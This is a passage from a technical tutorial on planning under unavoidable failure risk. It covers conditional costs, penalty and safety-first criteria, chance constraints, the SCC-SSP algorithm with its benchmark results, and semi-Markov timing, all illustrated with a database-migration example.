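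Roche and colleagues prefer to average cost over successful runs and report the probability of success separately. They argue that if a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds did nothing to put out the fire. But averaging only over successful runs leaves out what the operator paid for the failed flight. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, considers both this mean and a mean over all runs, in which the cost of a failed run counts only until the goal becomes unreachable. If the migration program went on copying empty tables after losing the data, the second mean would leave out the cost of that copying.

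The mean length of successful runs can also fall when a system becomes more dangerous. If the recovery procedure stops working, so that r, the probability of moving from D to U, rises from 0.10 to 1, the unsafe probability of the fast action rises from 0.0099 to 0.091, while the mean length of a successful run falls from 9.99 steps to 9.09. The program works at the same speed, but the runs that used to succeed after a repair now fail, so the average includes only runs that never needed one.

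### The cost of failed runs as a ratio

The definition of conditional expectation gives

E[C | unsafe] = E[C; unsafe] / h.

The numerator is the average cost over all runs, counting each failed run at its full cost and every other run as zero. *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (2019) calls this kind of quantity a partial expectation. We write m(s) for its value when the run starts in s.

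To find m, consider one step from s. The agent pays c(s) whatever happens next, but the payment counts only if the run eventually fails, so it contributes c(s)h(s) on average. If the step leads to another non-absorbing state s′, the rest of the run contributes m(s′). If it leads to G or U, there is nothing more to pay. Therefore

m(s) = c(s)h(s) + Σ Q(s, s′) m(s′).

This equation has the same form as the one for h, with c(s)h(s) in place of the probability of entering the unsafe set U in one step. If the cost of a step depends on the next state s′, c(s)h(s) becomes the sum of P(s, s′)c(s, s′)h(s′) over all s′, where h is 1 in U and 0 in G.

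For the fast action, h(W) = 1/101 and h(D) = 11/101, so the equations are

m(W) = 1/101 + 0.89 m(W) + 0.01 m(D)

m(D) = 11/101 + 0.90 m(W).

Their solution is m(W) = 0.109 and m(D) = 0.207. Dividing m(W) by h(W) gives a mean of 10.99 steps for failed runs that start in W. For successful runs, the same calculation with 1 − h in place of h gives a numerator of 9.891, and dividing this by 1 − h(W) = 100/101 gives a mean of 9.99 steps. The numerators 0.109 and 9.891 sum to the overall mean of 10.

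A common mistake is to leave out the factor h(s) and add the full c(s) at each step. The equations then give the mean over all runs, and dividing that mean by h gives 1,010 steps instead of 10.99. Checking that the two numerators add up to the overall mean catches this error.

The ratio is harder to estimate from data than the overall mean because only about ten runs in a thousand fail under the fast action.

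### The conditioned chain

There is another way to get the same answer, which also describes how failures happen. If we look only at the runs that end in U, they again form a Markov chain, with transition probabilities

P(s, s′) h(s′) / h(s).

In *Finite Markov Chains* (1976), Kemeny and Snell derive this chain by conditioning on the absorbing state where the process ends. The construction is a Doob h-transform, which *Elfs, trees and quantum walks* (2022) uses for a walk conditioned on reaching one state before another.

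The formula makes a transition more likely if it leads to a state with a higher chance of failure than s. The new probabilities from s sum to 1 because h(s) is the average of h over the next states. When they are multiplied along a path from s to U, each h(s′) in a numerator cancels with the h(s′) in the next denominator. The product is the path's original probability divided by h(s), which is the path's probability given failure.

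The same construction with 1 − h describes the successful runs. For the fast action the probabilities are as follows.

| Transition | All runs | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| W to W | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| W to D | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| W to G | 0.10 | 0 | 0.101 |
| D to W | 0.90 | 0.082 | 1 |
| D to U | 0.10 | 0.918 | 0 |

In the chain of failed runs, the agent takes 1/0.11 = 9.09 steps on average to move from W to D. Let x be the mean number of steps from D to U. The agent takes one step from D, and with probability 0.082 that step returns it to W, where it needs 9.09 + x more steps on average to reach U. So x = 1 + 0.082 × (9.09 + x), which gives x = 1.90. The mean total from W to U is 9.09 + 1.90 = 10.99, as before.

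Kemeny and Snell also show that the expected number of visits to s′ in a failed run from s is N(s, s′)h(s′)/h(s), where N(s, s′) is the expected number of visits over all runs. Multiplying by c(s′) and summing over s′ gives m(s)/h(s), so the two methods agree. Failed runs average 9.90 visits to W and 1.09 to D, while successful runs average 9.90 to W and 0.09 to D. The expected number of visits to the starting state is the same for both kinds of run, because h(s′)/h(s) = 1 when s′ = s.

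This also explains why failed runs are exactly one step longer on average than successful ones, under either action. The number of steps before the agent leaves W for the last time does not depend on the outcome. Finishing then takes one more step, from W to G, while failing takes two, from W to D and from D to U.

Conditioning can change a process much more than this. Kemeny and Snell give the example of a walk along five positions that steps right with probability 2/3 and left with probability 1/3, and stops at either end. Among walks that finish at the left end, the probability of stepping left from the middle position rises from 1/3 to 7/9, so someone who saw only those walks would conclude that the process drifts left.

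Engineers can make the same mistake if they study only the logs of failed runs. In those logs, a failed backup leads directly to data loss 92% of the time, compared with 10% across all runs. The probabilities in the conditioned chain correctly describe past failures, but they would badly overstate the danger to a new run that has just reached D.

*Strong transience for one-dimensional Markov chains with asymptotically zero drifts* (2022) proves that the entire path up to the hitting time has the same distribution in the transformed chain as in the original chain given that it hits. We can therefore use the transformed chain to calculate the whole distribution of costs among failed runs, not just the mean. Under the fast action, just over half of failed runs end within eight steps, and about one in twenty lasts longer than 30.

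### Choosing the condition to suit the question

The mean over successful runs, 9.99 steps, is the right figure for how long a migration takes when it finishes. The number of steps used per finished migration also includes those in failed runs, so it is the mean over all runs divided by the probability of success, or 10/(100/101) = 10.1. The difference is small here but large in Roche and colleagues' example, where the risky route's expected cost is 25 per successful run but 13/0.4 = 32.5 per completed mission, counting failed runs.

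A failed run lasts 10.99 steps on average, but the time available to respond is much shorter because nothing is wrong for most of the run. If an alarm sounds when the program first enters D, the average warning is 1.90 steps, the mean time a failed run takes to go from D to U. This average is misleading because 92% of failed runs give only one step of warning, while the other 8% give about 12 on average. A technician who needs three steps to respond would arrive too late in at least 92% of failures. Most alarms would also not be followed by data loss, since only 11% of runs that reach D go on to lose the data.

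The expected cost of responding to a failure depends on which failure we condition on. Baier and colleagues give the example of the expected cost of repairs given that a particular failure scenario occurs. Suppose that each step in D costs 50, because restoring a backup needs specialist staff. The average repair bill over all runs is 4.95, but ten runs in eleven never need a repair. Given that the backup fails at least once, the average bill is 54.5. The company needs the first figure to price its migrations and the second to decide how much money to keep available for when a backup fails.

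Raising the cost of D also separates the conditional mean total costs, which become 14.4 for successful runs and 64.4 for failed runs. The mean over all runs is 14.9, which indicates almost nothing about the cost of a failed run.

### Adding a loss for the catastrophe itself

So far the cost of a failed run has included only the work done before the catastrophe. To include the damage, we can charge a loss L when the run enters U. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* does this in a model of a cloud service, where a failed request costs 1,000, a local repair costs 3 and a move to a backup instance costs 10.

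In the running example, with every step again costing 1, let L = 5,000. The expected loss under the fast action is

hL = 5,000/101 = 49.5,

and adding the running cost of 10 gives an expected total of 59.5. A successful run still costs 9.99 on average, while a failed run now costs 5,011. If the loss varies from one failure to another, L in this formula is the mean loss given failure.

The product hL can be used to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) uses a similar comparison, in which issuing a warning becomes preferable once the expected loss from a bridge failure exceeds the cost of the warning. In the running example, the expected loss is 49.5 from W and 545 from D. Judged by expected loss alone, a precaution that cost 200 and was certain to prevent the loss would therefore be worth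 buying in D but not in W.

### Rare large losses and frequent small ones

Multiplying probability by loss discards information about both. Suppose a second program never destroys the records but corrupts a few of them in 100 runs out of 101, and each repair costs 50. Its expected loss is 49.5, the same as that of the fast action. Over a hundred migrations, the second program almost always loses a total close to 4,950. The fast action loses nothing with probability 0.37, but it loses at least 10,000 with probability 0.26. A company with reserves of 8,000 can afford the second program, but the fast action has about a one-in-four chance of bankrupting it.

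Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to defining risk as probability times consequence. They prefer "probability and consequence", and describe risk by a list of scenarios with the probability and damage of each. Sorting the scenarios by damage gives a risk curve, which shows the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage. The expected loss is the mean of this distribution, and many different curves have the same mean.

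An organisation that bears very many independent losses, each small compared with its reserves, can reasonably rely on the mean loss, because its average loss will be close to the mean. This reasoning does not apply to a loss that would end the organisation, because the organisation would not be there to benefit from savings on later runs.

Reporting h and the mean loss given failure separately is better than reporting only their product, partly because readers who disagree about the value of the lost data can substitute their own figure for L. But the mean loss given failure doesn't show how much failures vary in severity. Suppose nine failures in ten cost 1,000, because most of the records survive elsewhere, and the tenth costs 41,000. The mean loss given failure is still 5,000 and the expected loss is still 49.5, but each migration now has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 41,000.

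Conditional value-at-risk can summarise the severe cases by averaging the loss over a chosen percentage of outcomes, those with the highest losses. Baier and colleagues mention it as a use of conditional expectations in risk management. For the worst 0.1% of migrations, it is 5,000 if every failure costs the same and about 40,600 if one failure in ten costs 41,000.

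## Choosing a policy when failure cannot be ruled out

In the running example, the fast action takes 10 steps on average and loses the data in one run in 101. The careful action takes 19.96 steps on average and loses the data in one run in 251. The better choice depends on how much delay the owner of the records will accept for a given reduction in risk, which cannot be determined from the transition probabilities. Planning researchers have proposed several criteria for such choices. Some assign a cost to failure, some rank safety above cost, and others limit the risk and minimise cost within that limit.

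### Putting a price on failure

The simplest criterion charges a loss L for each catastrophe and minimises

E[C] + Lh,

where C is the cost of a run until it enters G or U. The fast action then costs 10 + L/101 and the careful one 19.96 + L/251. The two are equal when

L = 9.96 / (1/101 − 1/251) ≈ 1,683,

so the careful action becomes the better choice once a catastrophe costs more than about 1,683 steps. If the loss is close to that figure, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can reverse the choice.

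Kolobov and colleagues call this kind of problem fSSPUDE, a stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends and a finite penalty. They noticed that charging the penalty only in dead ends has an odd consequence. Suppose that the only action in some state costs ε(L + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost from that state is ε(L + 1) + (1 − ε)L = L + ε. It is therefore worse than a dead end, although the agent can still reach the goal from it, and raising L doesn't help. Their solution is to let the agent give up in any state for the price L. The least expected cost J(s) then satisfies

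J(s) = min{ L, min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P_a(s, s′) J(s′) ] }.

Giving up works like an extra action that leads straight to the goal at cost L. This makes the problem an ordinary shortest-path problem, so standard algorithms can solve it and a stationary policy is optimal.

In the running example, the option to give up matters only when the loss L is very small. The agent never starts if L is below 10, and it abandons the migration at the first failed backup if L is between 10 and about 11.2. The criterion assigns the same loss L to giving up as to losing the data. That suits the traveller, who misses the concert and loses the price of the ticket either way. But a migration program that halts with the records intact does much less harm than one that destroys them, so a model of catastrophe needs a separate, smaller loss for stopping.

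Assigning a loss L to failure also gives the operator only indirect control over the risk. Every loss below 1,683 leads to an unsafe probability of 0.0099 and every loss above it to 0.0040, so an operator who wants 0.005 can't get it by adjusting L. Policies with very different risks can also have the same expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues describe an agent that can choose between an action that costs 3 and always reaches the goal, and an action that costs 1 and is equally likely to reach the goal or a dead end. With L = 4, both options have an expected cost of 3, so an algorithm may return either.

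Kolobov and colleagues also prove that, above some finite penalty, the optimal policies are exactly those that, among the safest policies, have the lowest expected cost when they succeed. In the running example that threshold is 1,683. They know of no principled way to find the threshold beforehand, although they think it is usually easy to guess. A penalty of 500 was high enough on all 21 of their benchmark problems, but in the running example it would make the fast action optimal. Using the fast action is a mistake only if the aim is to be as safe as possible. If losing the data is as bad for the company as 500 extra steps, and the company can bear such losses, it should use the fast action.

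### When failing early is cheap

A low penalty for failure can lead to worse results than a tie. In the example from Roche and colleagues in the previous section, even with a penalty of 10, the risky route had a lower expected cost than the safe one (19 against 20), although it succeeds only 40% of the time. With that penalty, a failed run costs 15, less than any successful run.

The safe route becomes better than the risky one once the penalty exceeds 11.7. Allowing the agent to give up anywhere removes the anomaly. With a penalty of 10, the agent would give up at once and incur the penalty, and with any penalty above 20 it would take the safe route. The risky route is not the best of the three choices at any penalty. The counterexample thus depends on a penalty too small to make the task worth attempting.

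The warning is still useful because planners often add an arbitrary penalty just to make the expected cost finite. This bias is much less of a concern when the penalty reflects the true cost of a real catastrophe, which is far greater than the cost of a run.

### Safety first, cost second

With an infinite penalty, expected cost can't rank policies that can all fail. Kolobov and colleagues therefore compare policies by their probability of success and use cost only to break ties:

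maximise 1 − h, then minimise E[C | success].

They call this problem iSSPUDE, where "i" stands for infinite. According to Roche and colleagues, if every action has a positive cost, iSSPUDE has the same optimal policies as S3P ("stochastic safest and shortest path"), which Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed in 2012. In the running example, the careful action is optimal under both criteria.

The program first finds the highest probability of success P*(s) from each state and deletes every action that does not attain it. It then replaces each remaining transition probability P_a(s, s′) with P_a(s, s′)P*(s′)/P*(s), as in the conditioned chain of the previous section, and solves an ordinary shortest-path problem. The conditional cost is easy to minimise because the probability of success is already fixed at P*(s), and the choice among the remaining actions does not change it.

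The tie-break can greatly affect how long a task takes. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) compares this kind of two-stage method with the model checker Storm, which was set only to maximise the probability of reaching a target. In the test problem, Frozen Lake, a robot crosses slippery ice with holes in it. In one layout, both policies reached the target with probability 0.91, but the two-stage policy took 12.9 steps on average when it succeeded, while Storm's took 149,358. Wandering in an area without holes does not reduce the probability of eventual success, so maximising that probability alone does not discourage it.

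The main objection to putting safety first is that it allows no trade-off between safety and cost. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that the criterion can accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in the probability of success. In their illustration, a person who wants to cross a river can swim from any point on the bank or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Swimming from further upstream lowers the risk of being swept over a waterfall, but only the bridge is completely safe, so the criterion always selects the bridge. In the running example, it would select the careful action even if a careful migration took a million steps. Few companies would accept such a rule for a database, though a person might accept it when failure means death.

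A variant, MCMP ("min-cost given max-prob"), also considers only the safest policies but then minimises the mean cost over all runs. Suppose two policies each succeed 90% of the time. The first costs 20 when it succeeds and 5 when it fails, and the second costs 19 and 50. S3P selects the second because it costs less when it succeeds. MCMP selects the first because its mean cost over all runs is 18.5 rather than 22.1. Failing early can therefore favour a policy under MCMP, but only among policies with the lowest probability of failure.

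### A utility for cost and success

Freire and Delgado's own proposal, GUBS ("goals with utility-based semantic"), maximises the expected value of

u(C) + K · 1[goal reached],

where u is a bounded function that decreases with cost, K is the utility of reaching the goal, and the last factor is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. If K is larger than the range of u, the agent prefers any successful run to any failed run, whatever their costs.

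This does not mean that it prefers the safest policy. Freire and Delgado show that a policy with success probability p′ can beat one with a higher probability p only if

p′/p > K / (K + range of u).

If K equals the range of u, a policy that succeeds only slightly more than half the time can rank above one that always succeeds, if its cost is much lower. In the running example, if u has a range of 1, K must be at least 167.3 to guarantee that the careful action ranks above the fast one, however long the careful action takes.

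For smaller values of K, the best action can depend on the cost so far. Freire and Delgado use u(C) = e^(−0.1C) in their experiments. With that function and K = 10, the agent in W should be fast for the first 17 steps and careful from then on. Each further step reduces u by less than the one before, while success is still worth 10, so speed matters less relative to safety as the run goes on. To compute such a policy, Freire and Delgado include the cost so far in the state and work backwards from a maximum cost.

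GUBS thus allows the trade-off that safety-first criteria rule out. But Roche and colleagues point out that K doesn't correspond directly to any probability of success. An operator who must keep the risk below a stated level has to try different values of K and check the risk that each one produces.

### A limit on the unsafe probability

Such an operator can instead set the limit ε directly and minimise cost within it:

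minimise E[C] subject to h ≤ ε.

Hong and colleagues (2021) studied chance-constrained shortest-path problems, which take this form with a fixed number of steps. When the number of steps is not fixed, the cost and the risk are both weighted sums of the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, so linear programming can solve the problem.

With a limit of 0.01, the running example's best policy is the fast action. With a limit of 0.003, no policy qualifies. With a limit of 0.005, the best policy is to pick an action at random before the run, the fast one with probability 0.172 and the careful one otherwise, which gives a mean length of 18.25 steps. A limit can produce intermediate risks that a penalty can't, because all limits between 0.0040 and 0.0099 correspond to the same penalty, 1,683, at which the two actions tie.

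The risk is 0.005 only before the action is drawn. If the fast action is drawn, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0.0099. If the company has promised each customer a risk of at most 0.005 under the action used, it must use the careful action every time.

A limit on the probability of failure also doesn't remove the incentive to accept low-cost failures. In Roche and colleagues' example, with no penalty for failure and a 30% limit on its probability, the policy with the lowest mean cost takes the risky route in half of all runs. Its mean cost is 16.5, and it fails in the full 30% of runs allowed. Its successful runs cost 21.4 on average, more than the 20 that the safe route would have cost.

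### Minimising only the cost of successful runs

To avoid paying for cheap failures, we can measure cost over successful runs only and keep the limit on risk:

minimise E[C | success] subject to h ≤ ε.

Otsubo formulated this problem and a version that uses the mean over all runs in 2024, and solved approximations of both. Roche and colleagues (2026) call the first problem the safety-constrained conditional-cost stochastic shortest path problem (SCC-SSP) and give an exact algorithm under certain assumptions. They write that they know of no existing planner for this objective, so they were apparently unaware of Otsubo's.

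The conditional objective is hard to optimise because it is a ratio, V/(1 − h), where V is the success-weighted cost, the partial expectation over successful runs from the previous section. Changing the action in any state can change both V and h, so the usual dynamic programme no longer works.

An example from Baier and colleagues shows how. They maximise a reward rather than minimise a cost, and r is a reward here, not the running example's probability of moving from D to U. At the start, the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. In one, it collects r and reaches the goal. In the other, it can either finish at once with no further reward or gamble. A gamble fails half the time, and otherwise adds 1 to the reward and returns the agent to the same state.

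If the agent always finishes at once, its mean reward over successful runs is r/2. If it always gambles, it never reaches the goal from the gambling state, so the only successful runs are those that collected r, and the mean is r. If it gambles exactly n times before finishing, the mean is

r + (n − r)/(2ⁿ + 1),

which is largest at n = r + 2. For r = 1, the agent should gamble three times, for a mean of 1.22. The best policy has to count its visits, so no stationary deterministic policy can match it.

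The agent gambles because a successful run with a small reward lowers the average, while a failed run is excluded from it. The reward below which gambling helps depends on r, which the agent can no longer collect once it is in the gambling state. Ordinary dynamic programming therefore fails here, because it chooses the best continuation from each state without considering branches the agent has already missed. If the run began in the gambling state, there would be no best policy, because gambling n times gives a conditional mean of n.

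For problems of this type, Baier and colleagues show how to check in polynomial time whether the maximum is finite. Deciding whether it exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The threshold problem is PSPACE-complete even when the process has no cycles. Their algorithm for the general case takes exponential time in the length of the input, but it is pseudo-polynomial, so it is practical when the rewards are small whole numbers. Their method for computing the best policy also takes exponential time.

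These algorithms work because the policy needs to remember only the current state and the accumulated reward, and because the agent should maximise its probability of success once that reward passes a level called the saturation point. This level can be very high. In one example, setting r = 2^k adds only about k binary digits to the description of the model but moves the saturation point to 2^k + 2.

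### Why the accumulated cost matters

Roche and colleagues prove a similar result for costs. Once we know the current state and the cost so far, the rest of the history has no effect on what the agent can achieve. A cost-dependent policy is therefore always sufficient, and they give an example in which no stationary policy is as good.

In that example, an agent can make a safe attempt, which costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.1, and try again if it fails. It can also make a risky attempt, which costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6 but otherwise ends in a dead end. If the agent must succeed at least 64% of the time, making one safe attempt and then, if that fails, a risky one meets the requirement exactly, with a mean cost of 5.84 over successful runs. The best stationary policy that randomises at each attempt costs 6.13, and choosing at random beforehand between "always safe" and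 "always risky" costs 8.66.

The advantage comes from the timing of the risk. A run that fails after a safe attempt has already accumulated a cost of 5, so its failure removes a higher-cost run from the average than an immediate failure does.

### The algorithm step by step

Roche and colleagues assume that all costs are positive whole numbers and that the operator sets a budget B. They replace each non-absorbing state s by the pairs (s, r), where r is now the accumulated cost, from 0 to B. A run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure. In the running example, a budget of 300 steps turns the two states W and D into 602 pairs, plus two absorbing states.

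Since r increases with every step, no run visits the same pair twice. Randomising during a run is therefore equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at random before it begins. Each deterministic policy has a success probability P and a success-weighted cost V. A random draw averages P and V over the policies, so the task is to choose the draw that minimises average V divided by average P, while keeping average P at least 1 − ε.

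Dinkelbach's method (1967) minimises the ratio by solving a series of simpler problems. Each round starts with an estimate λ of the lowest ratio and finds the policy that minimises V − λP. If the minimum is negative, that policy's ratio is below λ and becomes the next estimate. If the minimum is zero, λ is the lowest ratio any allowed policy can achieve. The method usually needs only a few rounds.

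The policy chosen for each of these problems must still meet the limit on risk. To enforce the limit, the program uses a Lagrange multiplier μ, which acts as an extra reward for success, and minimises V − (λ + μ)P. It raises μ if the resulting policy fails too often and lowers μ if the policy is safer than necessary. Repeatedly halving the range of μ leads either to a policy that meets the limit exactly or to two policies, one slightly too risky and one slightly safer than necessary.

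For given values of λ and μ, backward induction finds the best policy. The program applies a cost only at the end of a run. This is the run's total cost minus Λ for a success, where Λ = λ + μ, and zero for a failure. The computation starts with the pairs whose accumulated cost r is highest and works down to r = 0, so the values needed at each pair are already known. The work in one sweep is proportional to the number of states, the budget and the number of actions.

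If the program ends up with two policies, it mixes them so that the probability of success equals the limit. When P_L is the success probability of the riskier policy and P_R that of the safer one, the riskier policy receives the weight

(P_R − (1 − ε)) / (P_R − P_L).

An optimal policy therefore needs at most two deterministic cost-dependent policies, with one draw between them before the run.

In the running example with a limit of 0.005, λ = 18.22 and Λ ≈ 1,703. The multiplier is therefore about 1,684, very close to the penalty at which the two actions tied. A success after r steps is worth Λ − r, so the value of avoiding failure falls by 1 with every step. Once that value drops below about 1,669, the agent should switch from careful to fast. The best policy is to be careful for the first 34 steps with probability 0.72, or the first 35 with probability 0.28, and fast after that. GUBS led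 to the opposite order, fast first and careful later.

### Results on benchmark problems

Roche and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 instances of two standard planning problems. Nine were versions of Triangle Tireworld, in which a flat tyre may strand a car on a short route with few or no spares, but the car can avoid this by taking a longer route. The other seven were versions of the river problem. The original models had about 1,000 to 3,300 states, and adding the accumulated cost to the state raised this to about 71,000 to 1.5 million. The algorithm still solved every instance in under five seconds.

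They compared it with S3P and with linear programming that minimised expected cost plus a failure penalty of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, under the same limit on risk. For each of 20 required success probabilities, they kept the penalty that gave the lowest conditional cost.

| Mean reduction in conditional cost relative to S3P | Limit with penalty | SCC-SSP |
|---|---|---|
| Tireworld, 9 instances | 0–7% | 10–23% |
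| River, 7 instances | 0–40% | 23–50% |

The largest reduction at any single threshold was 61%. Roche and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may seem unfair, since neither baseline tries to minimise conditional cost, but reply that they know of no existing planner that does. The figures therefore measure how much the choice of objective matters on these problems, and are not evidence that the baselines perform badly on their own objectives.

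An operator who can accept only a small risk should also expect smaller reductions in cost. The 20 required success probabilities were evenly spaced, so many were far too low for work where failure would be catastrophic. In one Tireworld instance, the safest policy always succeeded, at a cost of 47.1. When the required success probability was 0.02, the new algorithm reduced the conditional cost to 28.4, but its policy failed in 98% of runs.

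In the same instance, the penalty gave little control over the probability of success. With a penalty of 100, the policy succeeded every time, whatever the required probability. With a penalty of 50, it succeeded about 94% of the time even when only 15% was required. The new algorithm's success rate stayed close to the required probability throughout.

The algorithm's assumptions limit where it can be used. The number of states grows in proportion to the budget, the method does not handle continuous costs, and the policy it finds is optimal only among those that stay within the budget. A fixed budget suits a task limited by a battery or a deadline, but is less suitable for one that may continue until it is finished.

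### The cost of the runs that fail

In the running example, every policy with an unsafe probability of exactly 0.005 has the same mean length over all runs, 18.25 steps. Among these policies, a lower mean for successful runs requires a higher mean for failed ones, so leaving out the cost of failed runs perversely favors policies whose failed runs are longer.

| Policy with an unsafe probability of 0.005 | All runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
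|---|---|---|---|
| Draw between fast and careful before the run | 18.25 | 18.25 | 17.6 |
| Careful for 34 or 35 steps, then fast | 18.25 | 18.22 | 24.5 |

The optimal conditional policy saves 0.03 steps per successful run by moving the extra risk into runs that are already long, without finishing any work sooner on average. In other models the effect can be stronger. Once the accumulated cost exceeds Λ, a success makes the objective worse, so the algorithm ranks failure above success. If the limit on risk is loose enough to have no effect, μ is zero and Λ is the mean cost of a successful run. A firefighting drone that had already taken longer than the average successful run could then improve the objective by crashing.

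In Otsubo's experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles or the surrounding wall. The safest policies usually took a long detour, and their successful runs had a mean cost of about 19.3. When the policies were instead allowed a failure probability of up to 0.05, that mean fell to about 16.1, and the robot failed in about 3% of 100,000 simulated runs.

Otsubo then raised the cost that follows a collision with the wall from 1 to 100. Under the policy that minimised cost over successful runs, the robot still hit the wall 264 times, compared with 279 before. Under the policy that minimised cost over all runs, it never hit the wall, although it hit the obstacles more often (3,083 times against 2,692) and its successful runs cost slightly more (16.28 against 16.09). The conditional objective counts only successful runs, so it did not penalise the more expensive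 kind of failure.

Roche and colleagues reply that the conditional cost is sometimes the correct measure, as with their firefighting drones, where the operator cares about how many arrive and how quickly. This is a good argument when all failures are equally bad and the operator has already decided how many to accept. It doesn't apply when some failures are much worse than others, as in Otsubo's experiment, or when the work done before a failure has a high cost. The operator can then set a separate limit for each kind of failure, or limit the average cost of failed runs as well. Both kinds of limit apply to averages over runs, so the same algorithm could include them with an additional multiplier for each.

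## Adding elapsed time with semi-Markov processes

So far a step has had no duration. Suppose each step in W takes one minute and each attempt to restore the backup in D takes 30 minutes. A ten-step run lasts 10 minutes if the program never enters D, and 39 minutes if it spends one of the ten steps there.

Counting steps can rank two actions wrongly. If a restoration took more than about 169 minutes, the careful action's runs would be shorter on average as well as safer, because they visit D less often.

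### The semi-Markov kernel

The holding time is the time a process spends in a state before its next move. Wen, Cui and Huo (2025), in *The Risk Probability Optimal Problem for Infinite Discounted Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, classify decision models by the distribution of this time. The holding time is constant in a discrete-time MDP, exponentially distributed in a continuous-time MDP, and can follow any distribution in a semi-Markov decision process.

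The semi-Markov kernel describes the next state and the holding time together:

Q_a(s, s′, t) = P(the next state is s′ and the stay in s lasts at most t, given action a in s).

As t grows, Q_a(s, s′, t) rises to the ordinary transition probability Q_a(s, s′). Similarly, b_a(s, t) is the probability that the next move enters the unsafe set and happens within time t. A move from W to W counts as a new stay, so each minute of work is one stay.

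*First Passage Moments of Finite-State Semi-Markov Processes* (Warr and Cordeiro, 2018) writes the kernel as the probability of the next state times the distribution of the holding time given that next state. If the holding time in D has the same distribution F whatever the next state is, then b(D, t) = 0.10 F(t) and Q(D, W, t) = 0.90 F(t).

The two parts are not always independent. Suppose a successful restoration takes exactly 30 minutes, but the data can be lost at any moment during it, at a constant rate that makes the overall probability of loss r = 0.10. A stay that ends in W then lasts 30 minutes, while one that ends in U lasts 14.7 minutes on average. A model that used the same distribution of durations for both would place the losses too late.

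The agent chooses an action only when a stay begins. If it can also intervene during a stay, for example by abandoning a restoration after 20 minutes, the state must include the time elapsed since the stay began. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a semi-Markov process Markov by adding to the state a clock that restarts at each jump. Exponentially distributed stays need no clock because the distribution of the time remaining does not depend on the time already spent.

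### Why holding times leave the unsafe probability unchanged

If we record only the sequence of states, not the times, we get an ordinary Markov chain called the embedded chain. A run eventually enters U if and only if its embedded chain does. *First Passage Risk Probability Optimality for Continuous Time Markov Decision Processes* (Huo and Wen, 2019) uses this equivalence to check whether a process is certain to reach a target set.

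The unsafe probability of the fast action is therefore still 1/101, whether a restoration takes a second or a week. This holds only if every stay in a state eventually ends and the policy doesn't depend on elapsed time. If a policy switches actions after an hour, for example, the embedded chain depends on how long restorations take.

The transition probabilities must also stay the same when the holding times change. They change if the data can be lost at any moment during a restoration. In that case, halving the restoration time from 30 minutes to 15 lowers r from 0.10 to 0.051 and h(W) from 0.0099 to 0.0051. The formula for h still doesn't contain the holding times, but it contains r, which depends on them.

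### Expected time and its spread

The expected length of a run is the expected number of visits to each state times the mean holding time there, summed over the states. Under the fast action it is

9.90 × 1 + 0.099 × 30 = 12.87 minutes.

The careful action takes 21.12 minutes, which is 64% longer, although it takes twice as many steps. If the holding time in D does not depend on the next state, the visit counts for successful and failed runs convert to minutes in the same way.

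| Fast action, from W | Mean steps | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10.00 | 12.87 |
| Successful runs | 9.99 | 12.57 |
| Failed runs | 10.99 | 42.57 |

Failed runs are only one step longer than successful ones, but that step is a stay in D, so they last 30 minutes longer.

To find the spread, let X be the length of the first stay and T the time until the run ends. After the first stay the run either is over or continues from s′ for a further time T′, so T² = X² + 2XT′ + T′². Taking expectations gives an equation for the second moment m₂ in terms of the mean m₁:

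m₂(s) = E[X²] + 2 Σ E[X; next state s′] m₁(s′) + Σ Q(s, s′) m₂(s′).

Here E[X; next state s′] is the mean of X, with the stay counted as zero unless it leads to s′. The equation has the same matrix I − Q as the equation for h, but different constants. Higher moments can be computed the same way, each from the lower ones. Under the fast action, the standard deviation of a run's duration is 15.4 minutes if every restoration takes exactly 30 minutes, and 18.1 minutes if restoration times are exponential with the same mean.

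Warr and Cordeiro derive such formulas for all moments, if the process can reach the target from every state. In their example, a patient stays in state 1 for a mean of 6 time units and then always moves to state 2. From there the patient returns to state 1 with probability 0.8, after a mean of 0.7, or moves to state 3 with probability 0.2, after a mean of 1.1. The mean time from state 1 to state 3 is 33.9, most of it spent in repeated stays in state 1. Without any return to state 1, the mean would be 7.1.

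Neither G nor U alone meets their condition, because a run that enters one can never reach the other. The mean time to reach U is infinite for the same reason as the expected cost of reaching the goal. Merging G and U into one target gives the time until the run ends, and the conditioned chain gives the time to U among failed runs.

### The renewal equation

Let h(s, t) be the probability that a run enters the unsafe set within time t of arriving in s. The first move may enter U by time t. Or it may lead, after a stay of length x, to another non-absorbing state s′, with t − x left. Adding the cases gives the renewal equation

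h(s, t) = b(s, t) + Σ ∫₀ᵗ Q(s, s′, dx) h(s′, t − x),

where Q(s, s′, dx) is the probability that the stay has length about x and leads to s′. As t goes to infinity, the equation turns into h = Qh + b. If every stay lasts exactly one unit, it becomes the step-limited recursion.

For the fast action, with one-minute stays in W, it reads

h(W, t) = 0.89 h(W, t − 1) + 0.01 h(D, t − 1) for t ≥ 1

h(D, t) = 0.10 F(t) + 0.90 ∫₀ᵗ h(W, t − x) dF(x),

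with h(W, t) = 0 for t < 1.

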